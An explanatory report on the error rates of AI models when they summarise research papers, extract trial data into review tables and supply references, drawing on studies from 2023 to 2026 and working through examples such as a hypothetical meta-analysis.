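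In the best set-up, ChatGPT received only the objectives and main results, and fewer than 10% of its summaries were factually inconsistent with the abstract. The experts found no fabricated statements in ChatGPT's summaries, but they found wrong details. For example, one summary gave the number of trials in a review as four when it was two. The experts didn't think this mistake could harm a patient, but it would matter to someone collecting the numbers.

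Some studies of "hallucination" use scores that can't detect a wrong number. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six open models write 336 summaries of eight abstracts about yeast, and scored them by how closely their wording and meaning matched the abstracts. If a 100-word summary changes a hazard ratio from 0.78 to 0.87, the other 99 words still match, so a score based on shared words hardly changes. Repeating a sentence from the abstract in the prompt improved the word-based scores, even when Jaaouine and King picked the sentence at random, but that may only be because the models copied more.

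### The 73% figure

The best-known statistic about AI summaries of research is probably the "up to 73%" from Peters and Chin-Yee, which measures overgeneralization and doesn't count invented figures. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 73% comes from one comparison, in which 20 of 100 medical abstracts already contained what they defined as a broad conclusion, such as a present-tense claim about a whole category of patients. When Llama 3.3 70B summarized the same abstracts with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, 93 of its summaries contained one, an increase of 73 percentage points.

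The table shows this increase, in percentage points, for the newer models in the study. The "step by step" prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps.

| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" prompt | "No inaccuracies" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
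| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The 73% figure is the worst result, from one model with one prompt. The rate rises to 91% if we count only the 80 abstracts that had no broad conclusion to begin with, because Llama broadened 73 of them. The instruction to avoid inaccuracies worsened the results of every newer model tested with it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

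In a typical case, an abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence contains no wrong number, but it omits the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

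How serious the 73% figure is depends partly on how much a change of tense matters. Peters and Chin-Yee's detailed breakdown for four older models shows that, in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries is identical to the number that moved from the past tense to the present. Their definition of a claim about a whole category also requires the present tense, which explains the match. For these models, at least, the headline measure seems to be a count of tense changes. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" can mislead, as Peters and Chin-Yee argue, but many readers would consider it a much smaller fault than a made-up confidence interval.

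Publicity for the study blurred the distinction. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's own university, Utrecht, opens with the claim that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The rest of the item explains the exaggeration properly, but a reader who stops at the opening could easily think that three in four summaries get the facts wrong.

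The news item also repeats a subtler human error from the paper, a misattributed number. It says AI summaries were "nearly five times" as likely as human ones to contain broad conclusions, but the 4.85 behind this claim is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and when an outcome is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of chances. Peters and Chin-Yee also use an odds ratio when they describe Llama's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion. The raw shares with the simple prompt were 89% and 20%, which makes the summaries about four and a half times as likely to contain one.

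The human-written summaries used for comparison came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. Their claims were not significantly broader than those in the original articles, though summaries written by press offices might well have been broader.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned to broaden claims from their training text, or from human raters who prefer confident answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted unqualified statements such as "the drug reduces pain" more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend. A model may therefore also broaden a claim because it has misread the original.

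### Tests of models from 2026

Almost all the evidence so far concerns models that people no longer use much. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 between March and May 2026. These models are much newer, though not the latest. In one part of the test, each model summarized 4,188 research papers for the general public. The models were prompted to preserve values, units, confidence intervals, p-values and sample sizes.

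Four automatic methods split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the paper. On average, the paper supported 72–75% of the models' claims and 69% of the claims in human-written news articles about the same papers.

A quarter probably overstates how much of what current models write about papers is made up, because the prompt asked for definitions and everyday analogies, which a paper seldom contains. The checking is also imperfect or very strict, since even the human-written summaries of European Union laws, in another part of the study, scored only 85%. But added background can't explain everything, because the models again scored 72–75% when they wrote abstracts from transcripts of conference talks with a prompt that prohibited outside information. The human abstracts scored 80%. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, did the splitting and checking for all four methods.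 None of the scores separates numbers from other claims.

For numbers, the most useful part is a small case study. Liu and colleagues gave the five models the text of their own paper, which none of them could have seen in training, and asked for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. The prompt again told the models to preserve quantitative details. Liu and colleagues found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Three involved numbers:

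| Model | In the AI-written abstract | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | eight linguistic metrics | seven |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | threshold of 0.7 for Cohen's kappa | threshold of 0.70 for Krippendorff's alpha, a different measure of agreement |
| Qwen3.5 | human lead of 0.08 to 0.13 on one factuality test | human lead of 0.04 to 0.13 across four tests |

The first is a distorted number, and the second is a misattributed one. Liu and colleagues classify the third as fabricated, which fairly describes the claim, although both of its values appear in the paper. 0.13 is the top of the overall range, and 0.08 appears in a passage about the variety of vocabulary.

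One paper is far too few to estimate an error rate. The five abstracts contain only about twenty numbers, most of which are easy ones such as "five datasets". On the other hand, the graders knew the paper better than any outside reviewer could. The case study does show that strong models from early 2026 could get a simple count wrong even when they had the full text and were explicitly told to be careful.

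AI summaries seem to become less accurate as papers get longer. Liu and colleagues divided research papers into three groups by length and had LLM judges rate the summaries for faithfulness on a five-point scale. Human summaries scored 0.26 points higher than AI summaries for the shortest papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest. In 2023, Tang and colleagues found that ChatGPT made more errors when given a whole abstract than when given only its objectives and results. If this pattern holds generally, most tests underestimate the errors in summaries of full papers, because they use abstracts.

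### Leaderboards

Summarization leaderboards cover new models sooner than academic studies do. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, runs the best-known one. Each model summarizes the same set of articles, and another model checks the summaries for statements the articles don't support. The error rates depend heavily on the articles and the checking model.

| Leaderboard | Date | Share with unsupported content |
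|---|---|---|
| Vectara, original articles | August 2025 | 0.6% for the best model, 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.8% for o3-mini-high |
| FaithJudge, selected models | 2025 | 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.5% for o3-mini-high, 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B |
| Vectara, newer articles | March 2026 | 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The first row comes from a copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms and the second from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The third comes from Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), which is a weaker source because it is a blog comparison of chatbots.

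OpenAI's o3-mini-high appears in the first two rows, and its rate is about 16 times higher in the second because the tests differ. FaithJudge covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries, and its checker is an LLM judge that sees examples of errors marked by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that Vectara's researchers built it because of limitations in existing detectors. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means the model answers from documents it is given.) Vectara later replaced its original articles with a harder set to test the limits of the strongest models.

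Claims that "AI hallucinates less than 1% of the time" and that it hallucinates 10% of the time may both come from Vectara, a few months apart. Neither figure is specific to research papers or to numbers. A model could do well on Vectara's leaderboards and still mix up the columns of a results table, because most of the articles they use probably don't have one.

### Rare or common?

The evidence that errors are now rare comes from short texts and from counts of outright inventions. As early as 2023, experts found no fabricated statements in ChatGPT's summaries, and the *SciZoom* annotators found no unsupported items in 50 papers. In the later check of the newsletter, a cheap model got only one of 30 sample sizes wrong. Newer models are better at nearly everything else, so they are unlikely to be worse at copying a sample size from an abstract.

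The evidence that errors remain common comes from tests with longer texts and stricter definitions of error. All five models that summarized the paper by Liu and colleagues made at least one mistake, and about a tenth of leading models' summaries on Vectara's harder test contained unsupported content. The annotator for Williams found clear violations in nearly half or more of the summaries. Some of these errors are additions that a reader might welcome, and many do not involve numbers.

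The two cases conflict less than they appear to, partly because a low error rate per number can still mean that many summaries contain an error, so people can describe the same errors as rare or common.

On this evidence, a current model asked for the sample size in a short abstract will almost always give the right one. Summarizing a full paper with a dozen results is riskier, and the most likely error is a real number put in the wrong place or slightly altered. It is uncertain how much riskier this is. Liu and colleagues' case study checked every claim the 2026 models made, but only for one paper. A larger test wouldn't be hard to run. Summaries of fifty papers, with twenty numbers in each, would give 1,000 numbers to check. Even if errors cluster in some summaries, that would measure numerical accuracy better than the leaderboards do.

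Errors are easier to find when a model has to combine several papers. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), researchers had a Gemini model and a GPT model draft updates to treatment guidelines for a type of lymphoma. Of the study end points that the drafts stated explicitly, Gemini got 20 of 23 right and GPT got 16 of 26 right. GPT also extracted the wrong data from a study in 15 places.

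## Error rates when AI fills in tables of study data

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital, and often combines their results. Reviewers first have to do *data extraction*, which Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, defines as transcribing data from studies into standardized tables. They choose the columns in advance. For the hypothetical heart failure trial, the row might list 620 patients in each group, 137 and 170 patients admitted, a hazard ratio of 0.78, and a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.97.

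Usually two people fill in the table separately and compare their answers, or one fills it in and the other checks it. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently.

Extraction tests numerical accuracy more directly than a free summary does. A model can leave the hard numbers out of a summary, and graders then have to decide whether a missing number matters. An extraction table has a known number of cells, each with a right answer, which may be "not reported", so graders can calculate an error rate per cell. They can also separate missing values from wrong ones, which the main count for the Trial Files newsletter didn't do. However, many cells contain text, such as the country or study design, and these are usually easier, so an average for the whole table can hide a poor result for the numbers.

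### Missing, wrong and fabricated values

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies of treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model had to fill in 504 cells of background information, such as the patients' characteristics, and 208 cells of outcomes, such as deaths. Oami and colleagues give each type of error as a share of all errors. Dividing their counts from the first session, with the plain prompt, by the number of cells gives these error rates:

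| Cells | Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ChatGPT-4o | 9.1% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Background | Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Background | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Outcomes | ChatGPT-4o | 29.8% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Outcomes | Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Outcomes | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The "incorrect" category covers data from the wrong group, outcome or time point, so it mostly corresponds to misattributed numbers. The models rarely fabricated values, each doing so in one or two outcome cells.

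An error rate calculated over all cells can make a model that leaves many blank look more accurate than it is. Gemini entered a wrong or fabricated value in 2.9% of the 208 outcome cells, but it filled in only about 72 of them, and 8.3% of those were wrong or fabricated, compared with 1.6% of the cells Claude filled in.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, also found that most errors were omissions. They ran three models with several prompting methods on 58 clinical trials and recorded about 22,000 errors. Of these, 88% were missing values, 10% were wrong values, and the rest were vague answers or wrong units. In one case, a model gave the size of the control group as 32 instead of 17. In another, it gave the proportion of males in the treatment group as 10%, the figure for the whole trial, instead of 5%. Li and colleagues label all errors except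 omissions "hallucinated", so they don't give a separate rate for fabricated numbers.

Incorrect data is sometimes more common than missing data. Martin, Roussi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Use of ChatGPT in Data Extraction*, repeatedly ran ChatGPT 4.0 on the same four documents and found incorrect data in 17.5% of instances, missing data in 9.7% and fabricated data in 1.2%. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, reports 13.4% incorrect, 7.9% missing and 5.3% incomplete. The balance probably depends on the papers and on how strongly the prompt encourages a model to leave a cell blank.

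AI is more likely to make up a value when the paper doesn't report one. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, asked ChatGPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls, in two separate sessions. Of the 484 answers, 5.2% contained false information, and the share was higher when the paper didn't report the item. The two sessions' answers received the same grade 98.2% of the time for reported items but only 77.2% of the time for unreported ones. ChatGPT sometimes made up an answer even when the prompt first asked whether the study had collected the data. A table with many columns for items that most papers don't report is therefore likely to contain more fabricated values than a table with few columns.

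### Results are usually harder than study design

Models' errors tend to fall in the cells that a review needs most. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested TrialMind, their own system built around LLMs such as GPT-4, on 1,334 values from cancer studies. The table shows the share of TrialMind's answers that had no basis in the source paper, which they call hallucinations, and the share of available values it missed.

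| Type of field | Values tested | Hallucinated | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 696 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Population | 353 | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Results | 285 | 13.8% | 7.0% |

Many of the errors counted in the 13.8% were misattributed numbers rather than fabricated ones, because TrialMind confused similar outcomes, such as a "complete response", in which the tumour disappears, and an "overall response", which also includes tumours that shrink.

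The split also seems to leave out many errors. In reviews of immunotherapy, only 42% of TrialMind's answers about results were right, and the rates in the table are far too low to explain that. The remaining errors were presumably wrong values for items the paper did report.

TrialMind also has a procedure for results that records where each number came from and does the calculations in code. With this procedure, its accuracy for immunotherapy was 70%. Wang and colleagues sorted 76 of the remaining errors into 36 inaccurate values, 27 failures to extract anything, 10 cases where the data were not in the file, and 3 hallucinations. A typical inaccurate value came from a paper that first gave the total number of patients who received a treatment and later gave results for those with one type of lung cancer. The review needed the smaller group, but the system could easily take the total.

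The type of error also varies by type of data. In the health economics case study, 25.4% of extracted costs were incorrect, compared with 8.9% of patient characteristics, but patient characteristics were missing more often than any other type of data. A paper may report costs for several years, currencies and kinds of care, so an AI can choose the wrong figure in many ways.

The same system's accuracy can differ greatly between sets of papers. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports 72.6% accuracy for a GPT-4o system on the papers used to develop it, and 96.3% on an outside set. A version with o3 scored 75.3% on a separate set. The developers thought the system could help with text but was still inadequate for numbers.

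Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 85.4% of fields and completely wrong in 6.5%, while Gemini was fully correct in 84.9% and completely wrong in 5.5%. The remaining answers were partly right, often because they gave a correct average but left out its range. Both models did better on outcomes, where 86% of fields were fully correct, than on the repeat operation, where only 69% were. In the fields about the repeat operation, they sometimes reported a technique from the first operation instead.

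These rates are better than those of most 2024 models, although differences in the papers and grading rules prevent a direct comparison. Newer models have since replaced both and would probably do better.

### Prompts and repeated runs

The most useful change to a prompt seems to be naming the outcomes the review needs. When Li and colleagues did this, Gemini-2.0-flash found 76.0% of the statistical results, up from 44.5%, and 95.2% of its answers were correct, up from 91.1%. GPT-4o-mini found 38.1% of the results, up from 21.4%, but its answers became slightly less accurate.

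Asking a model to review its own work is less reliable. In Li and colleagues' study, the share of values found rose by only 1.8 percentage points on average. In Oami and colleagues' first session, self-review reduced Gemini's missing outcomes from 136 to 73 but increased ChatGPT's from 62 to 77 and Claude's from 26 to 41. It also reduced Gemini's fabricated background values from 11 to 1.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the same model with the same prompt often gives different answers. Oami and colleagues repeated the whole extraction in three sessions. Answers about outcomes were consistent across sessions only 45% of the time for ChatGPT, 57% for Gemini and 66% for Claude. For background information, consistency was 76%, 91% and 90%, respectively.

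Martin and colleagues ran their four documents three times a day for a week and then once a day for four weeks. The number of participants, one of the simplest items, was right in 61.8% to 100% of runs, depending on the document. Accuracy varied over time with no clear trend. A study that runs each paper only once may therefore measure accuracy when it is unusually high or low, and its confidence interval won't normally reflect that variation.

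### When two models agree

A single model can't be relied on, so an obvious approach is to have two models extract the data, as two people would. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reports that accuracy reaches 94% when two models agree, and that hallucinations fall from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extract 23 items from reports of ten clinical trials. In the test set, the two models' answers agreed in 342 of 391 cases, and 94% of those answers were right. In the other 49 cases, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

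The 94% and the 0.25% therefore apply only to the answers on which the models agreed. A hallucination rate of 2.5% means about ten hallucinated answers per model, and 0.25% of the agreed answers is about one. Roughly nine of the ten were therefore among the 49 disagreements, which someone has to resolve. Comparing the models' answers is still useful, because a person can check 49 answers much faster than 391. But the 0.25% rate is very uncertain because it is based on about one case.

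When the two models disagreed, Khan and colleagues also showed each one the other's answer. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disagreements, but only 76% of those answers were right. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right once a model has seen the other's answer.

An answer is more likely to be right when two models reach it independently. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of items and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. If they gave the same wrong answer every time both were wrong, 1.2% of their agreed answers would be wrong (0.01 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.012). The real figure would be lower, because two models that invent a number will seldom invent the same one.

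In the study by Khan and colleagues, each model was right about 90% of the time, but 6% of the answers they agreed on were wrong, five times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Most of these were items that both models had missed. Comparing answers can't reveal a value that both models overlooked. Voting has the same limitation. Li and colleagues merged the answers of three models, mainly by majority vote, and the merged table contained 43.0% of the statistical results, slightly fewer than the best model had found alone.

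GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also tended to make errors in the same fields. Of the 384 fields, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong in 21, and both were wrong in 15. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about one field (25 × 21 ÷ 384 = 1.4). Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report how often the two wrong answers matched. A reviewer who checked only the fields where the models' answers differed would have found at least 10 of GPT-5.2's 25 errors, and possibly all of them.

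(The abstract of that study says that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, or 95.1%. The results table adds up to 339, or 88.3%.)

Two models are most likely to make the same error when its cause lies in the paper or the prompt, such as an ambiguous table, a total printed more prominently than the subgroup, or a vaguely worded column heading. Similar training can also lead to shared errors. In the test of chatbots that had only article identifiers, all four named SPSS for a meta-analysis that had used different software. Using models from two companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

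### An independent test of Elicit

Many researchers use products designed for literature reviews instead of a general chatbot. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared one such product, Elicit, with ChatGPT-4o on 30 articles. They asked each tool for the population, the study design and the main variable of the review that had used the article. The table shows how often each answer contained all the relevant data.

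| Item | Elicit | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 28 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Study design | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Main variable of the review | 22 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Elicit advertises 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions. That is plausible, since in a July 2024 test it gave complete answers on population and study design in 58 of 60 cases (97%), although the product has changed since then. The advertised figure doesn't cover results. In the same test, Elicit's answers on the main variable were complete only 73% of the time. The difference between Elicit and ChatGPT was small enough to be due to chance.

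Four of Elicit's 90 answers and three of ChatGPT's contained incorrect data. Five of these seven answers included a value that was nowhere in the article. Another had a real value with the wrong label, and the last was a calculation based on the wrong values. Seven cases are too few to establish which type of error is most common, but they show that both tools could fabricate a number even when given the article.

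Elicit and ChatGPT erred on the same items somewhat more often than chance would predict. Elicit gave 10 faulty answers and ChatGPT gave 14. Both failed on four items, compared with about 1.6 expected if their errors were independent. All four items involved data in tables. The tools made the same error on only one of them, so comparing their answers would have exposed the errors on the other three.

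### Tables and charts

Some of the difficulty with filling in tables comes from extracting text from PDFs, before the model reads it. Gong and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4 was 68.8% accurate when software extracted the text and 100% accurate when a person selected it. The person also found the relevant passage for the model, so extraction errors don't account for the whole gap.

A paper may plot a result in a chart without printing the number. Human reviewers often use a program such as PlotDigitizer, which converts the position of a point on a graph into a value. Reviewers had used this method for four of the items in the Elicit test. Helms Andersen and colleagues didn't ask the AI tools to read graphs, and they ignored those values when grading, so their results aren't evidence for or against Elicit's claim that it extracts data from charts.

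A number read off a chart is an estimate, so testers have to decide how much error to allow. If the heart failure paper showed the placebo group's 27.4% only as a bar, 27% and 28% would both be reasonable readings, but 35% would not. An answer of 27.43% would be closer to the true value than 27% or 28%, but nobody could read the chart that precisely.

Problems can also arise when a model designs the table itself. If a user asks for a comparison of several trials, the model might create a column called "reduction in admissions". For the heart failure trial, it could enter 22% (from the hazard ratio), 19% (from the risk ratio) or 5.3 percentage points (the absolute difference). All three can be derived from the paper, but if the model uses different measures for different trials, the figures in the column aren't comparable. Fixed column definitions prevent this, which is one reason systematic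 reviewers write them in advance.

Even a model that reads a table correctly can draw a false conclusion from it. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (September 2026) had four open models write up to 20 statements about each of 100 artificial tables, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". The tables had 15 rows and up to ten columns. The researchers measured whether each statement was true and whether it was *grounded*, meaning it referred only to things and values in the table.

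One sample table includes a 68-year-old patient with a body mass index (BMI) of 31.0 and a 46-year-old with a BMI of 33.3. The statement "All patients with a BMI above 30 are over 60" would be grounded but false.

| Model | Grounded | True, by program | True, by human check of 30 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
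| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% |

Each model also wrote the program that checked its own statements. The programs made mistakes, mostly by marking true statements as false, so the figures from human checking are probably closer to the truth. The smallest model almost never referred to anything outside the table, but nearly half of its statements were wrong.

Strong models released in 2026 would presumably do better than these four on such small tables. But tables in real papers are larger and messier, and summaries of them often consist of this kind of claim, such as "most subgroups benefited".

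### Human extractors

Error rates of 5% or 10% are less alarming when compared with those of human reviewers. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one arm, people extracted the data without AI. In the other, a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) filled in the table and a person checked it.

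| Measure | AI with human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, including missed items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Supplied values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies. Missed items were the most common error both with and without AI assistance. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The results don't show whether Claude alone was as accurate as a person, because a human checker corrected some of its errors and the results don't count those separately.

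Jensen and colleagues compare ChatGPT's 5.2% rate of false answers with error rates from earlier research of 17.7% for one human extractor and 14.5% for two. This comparison is less convincing because the 5.2% leaves out incomplete and missing answers, which bring ChatGPT's total to 7.6%, and because the human figures come from other papers, which probably defined errors differently.

Human mistakes also affect measured AI error rates, because the reference answers usually come from people. Oami and colleagues checked the original papers and corrected the human table whenever they found a mistake. The reference answers for TrialMind came from published reviews, so an uncorrected mistake in a review would count against TrialMind. When AI error rates are close to human ones, some of the apparent AI errors may well be mistakes in the reference answers.

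Most of the direct comparisons involve models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes plans for a newer comparison.

### How one wrong count changes a pooled result

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies into one estimate, so a single extraction error can change the conclusion of a whole review. Suppose a review pools the heart failure trial with two smaller hypothetical trials:

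| Trial | Admitted on drug | Admitted on placebo | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure trial | 137 of 620 | 170 of 620 | 0.81 | 100 |
| Second trial | 48 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 0.80 | 32 |
| Third trial | 90 of 400 | 96 of 400 | 0.94 | 61 |

One standard method takes the logarithm of each risk ratio and averages the logarithms, giving more weight to more precise trials. If *a* of *n*₁ patients on the drug and *b* of *n*₂ on the placebo go into hospital, the trial's weight is

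1 ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂).

The pooled risk ratio is 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.97), so the drug appears to reduce admissions. The next table shows what happens if the model gets only the 137 wrong.

| Entry for the drug group | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 137 (correct) | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 147 | 0.88 | 0.76 to 1.01 |
| 173 | 0.96 | 0.84 to 1.10 |
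| Blank, so the trial is left out | 0.89 | 0.72 to 1.09 |

Changing one digit, from 137 to 147, makes the result no longer statistically significant. Swapping the last two digits, to get 173, makes the benefit almost disappear. The swap also raises the trial's weight from 100 to 119, because the formula treats a trial with more events as more precise.

A blank cell damages the result nearly as much as a wrong value, but a reviewer can see the blank and look up the number. A wrong value such as 173 looks plausible, so a reviewer may miss it. A model with many omissions and few wrong values may therefore be safer than one with fewer errors overall, provided that someone fills in the gaps.

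A meta-analysis of ten such trials needs 40 numbers. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 0.8% of values were wrong with AI and a human check. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong number among the 40 is 27%. At the human-only rate of 1.1%, it is 36%.

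## Invented references and references that do not support the number

A summary or literature review often credits a number to another paper. Suppose a chatbot writes that a 2023 trial in a well-known cardiology journal found a hazard ratio of 0.74 for a heart failure drug, but there was no such trial. The 0.74 has no source, even if it is a plausible result for that kind of drug.

Invented references are the easiest fabrications to count, because databases list most publications and software can look up a title in a fraction of a second. Checking a hazard ratio requires finding the right row of the right table. Audits of references therefore cover millions of papers, while the best figures for sample sizes in AI summaries come from 96 abstracts.

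Invented references can look convincing. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine an AI-written reference to a nonexistent paper on single-session mental health treatment. The listed first author does research on the subject and has published with both co-authors. The volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give each paper, starts the way the cited journal's DOIs do.

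Other references are to a real paper but have the wrong year, a missing author or a reworded title. Auditors have to decide how much can be wrong before they count a reference as non-existent.

### References written from memory

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) ran a controlled test of the references three models gave on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. On 10 March 2026, with web search switched off, they asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics. They asked for papers from 2020 or later and told the models not to fabricate any. Two specialists, who didn't know which model had written which reference, then looked up all 300.

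| Model | Any inaccuracy | Major error or non-existent | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

The last column is the one to compare with other studies of fabrication, because the first column includes errors as small as a wrong page number. The average for all three models does not represent any one of them well.

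The errors clustered by topic. Grok-4 made no mistakes in its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine of its ten references on each of two other topics did not exist. After Seifi and Seyfi allowed for this clustering, the difference between Grok-4's 50% and GPT-5.3's 27% could have been due to chance.

The models supplied no DOI or PubMed number for 54% of the non-existent references, compared with 26% of the others, so a missing identifier was some evidence that a reference did not exist. But three of the 85 non-existent references had a working identifier, and a reader who only tested the link would have accepted them.

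The test was harsh in that its prompt required exactly ten references, so a model that could recall only six had to give fewer than ten or make up four. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in 36 documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The number of invalid or inconsistent references rose as the citation requirements became stricter.

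Results from early chatbots were worse. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers in April 2023, when it couldn't search the web. Of the 115 references it gave, 47% did not exist, 46% were real but had errors, and 7% were fully correct. The most common error was a wrong PubMed number, which a model can't guess from the topic.

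GPT-4o did better in 2025. Naddaf and Quill report a test in which it wrote six literature reviews on mental health disorders, though they don't mention whether it could search. Nearly 20% of the 176 references did not exist, and 45% of the rest contained errors. The "nearly two-thirds" in the title of Petrova (2025), *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*, seems to come from adding the 20% to the 45%. But the 45% applies only to the references that exist, so the correct total is about 56%. Petrova also notes that errors were more common on less familiar topics.

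The newest models seem to be much better again. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a well-known 2023 experiment in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some models still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", which they define as no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining, so a fabrication rate of up to 11% would still count as expired.

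In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely invented reference and failed every time. But the model consistently added extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

Progress hasn't been steady, at least in law. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The early GPT-4o models hallucinated citations far less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives a court more to check.

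The topic can matter as much as the model. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, cites a hallucination rate of 0.6% for ChatGPT on scientific questions with a broad, established consensus. As with other facts, a model is more likely to reproduce a title correctly if it appeared many times in the training text.

Published rates also tend to describe models that people have stopped using. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 published comparisons of LLMs, found that the median model had been out for 474 days when the results appeared. Seifi and Seyfi published within six months of their test, but even their 28.3% is probably too high for someone using a leading model with search at the end of 2026.

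### How Zhao and colleagues counted 146,932

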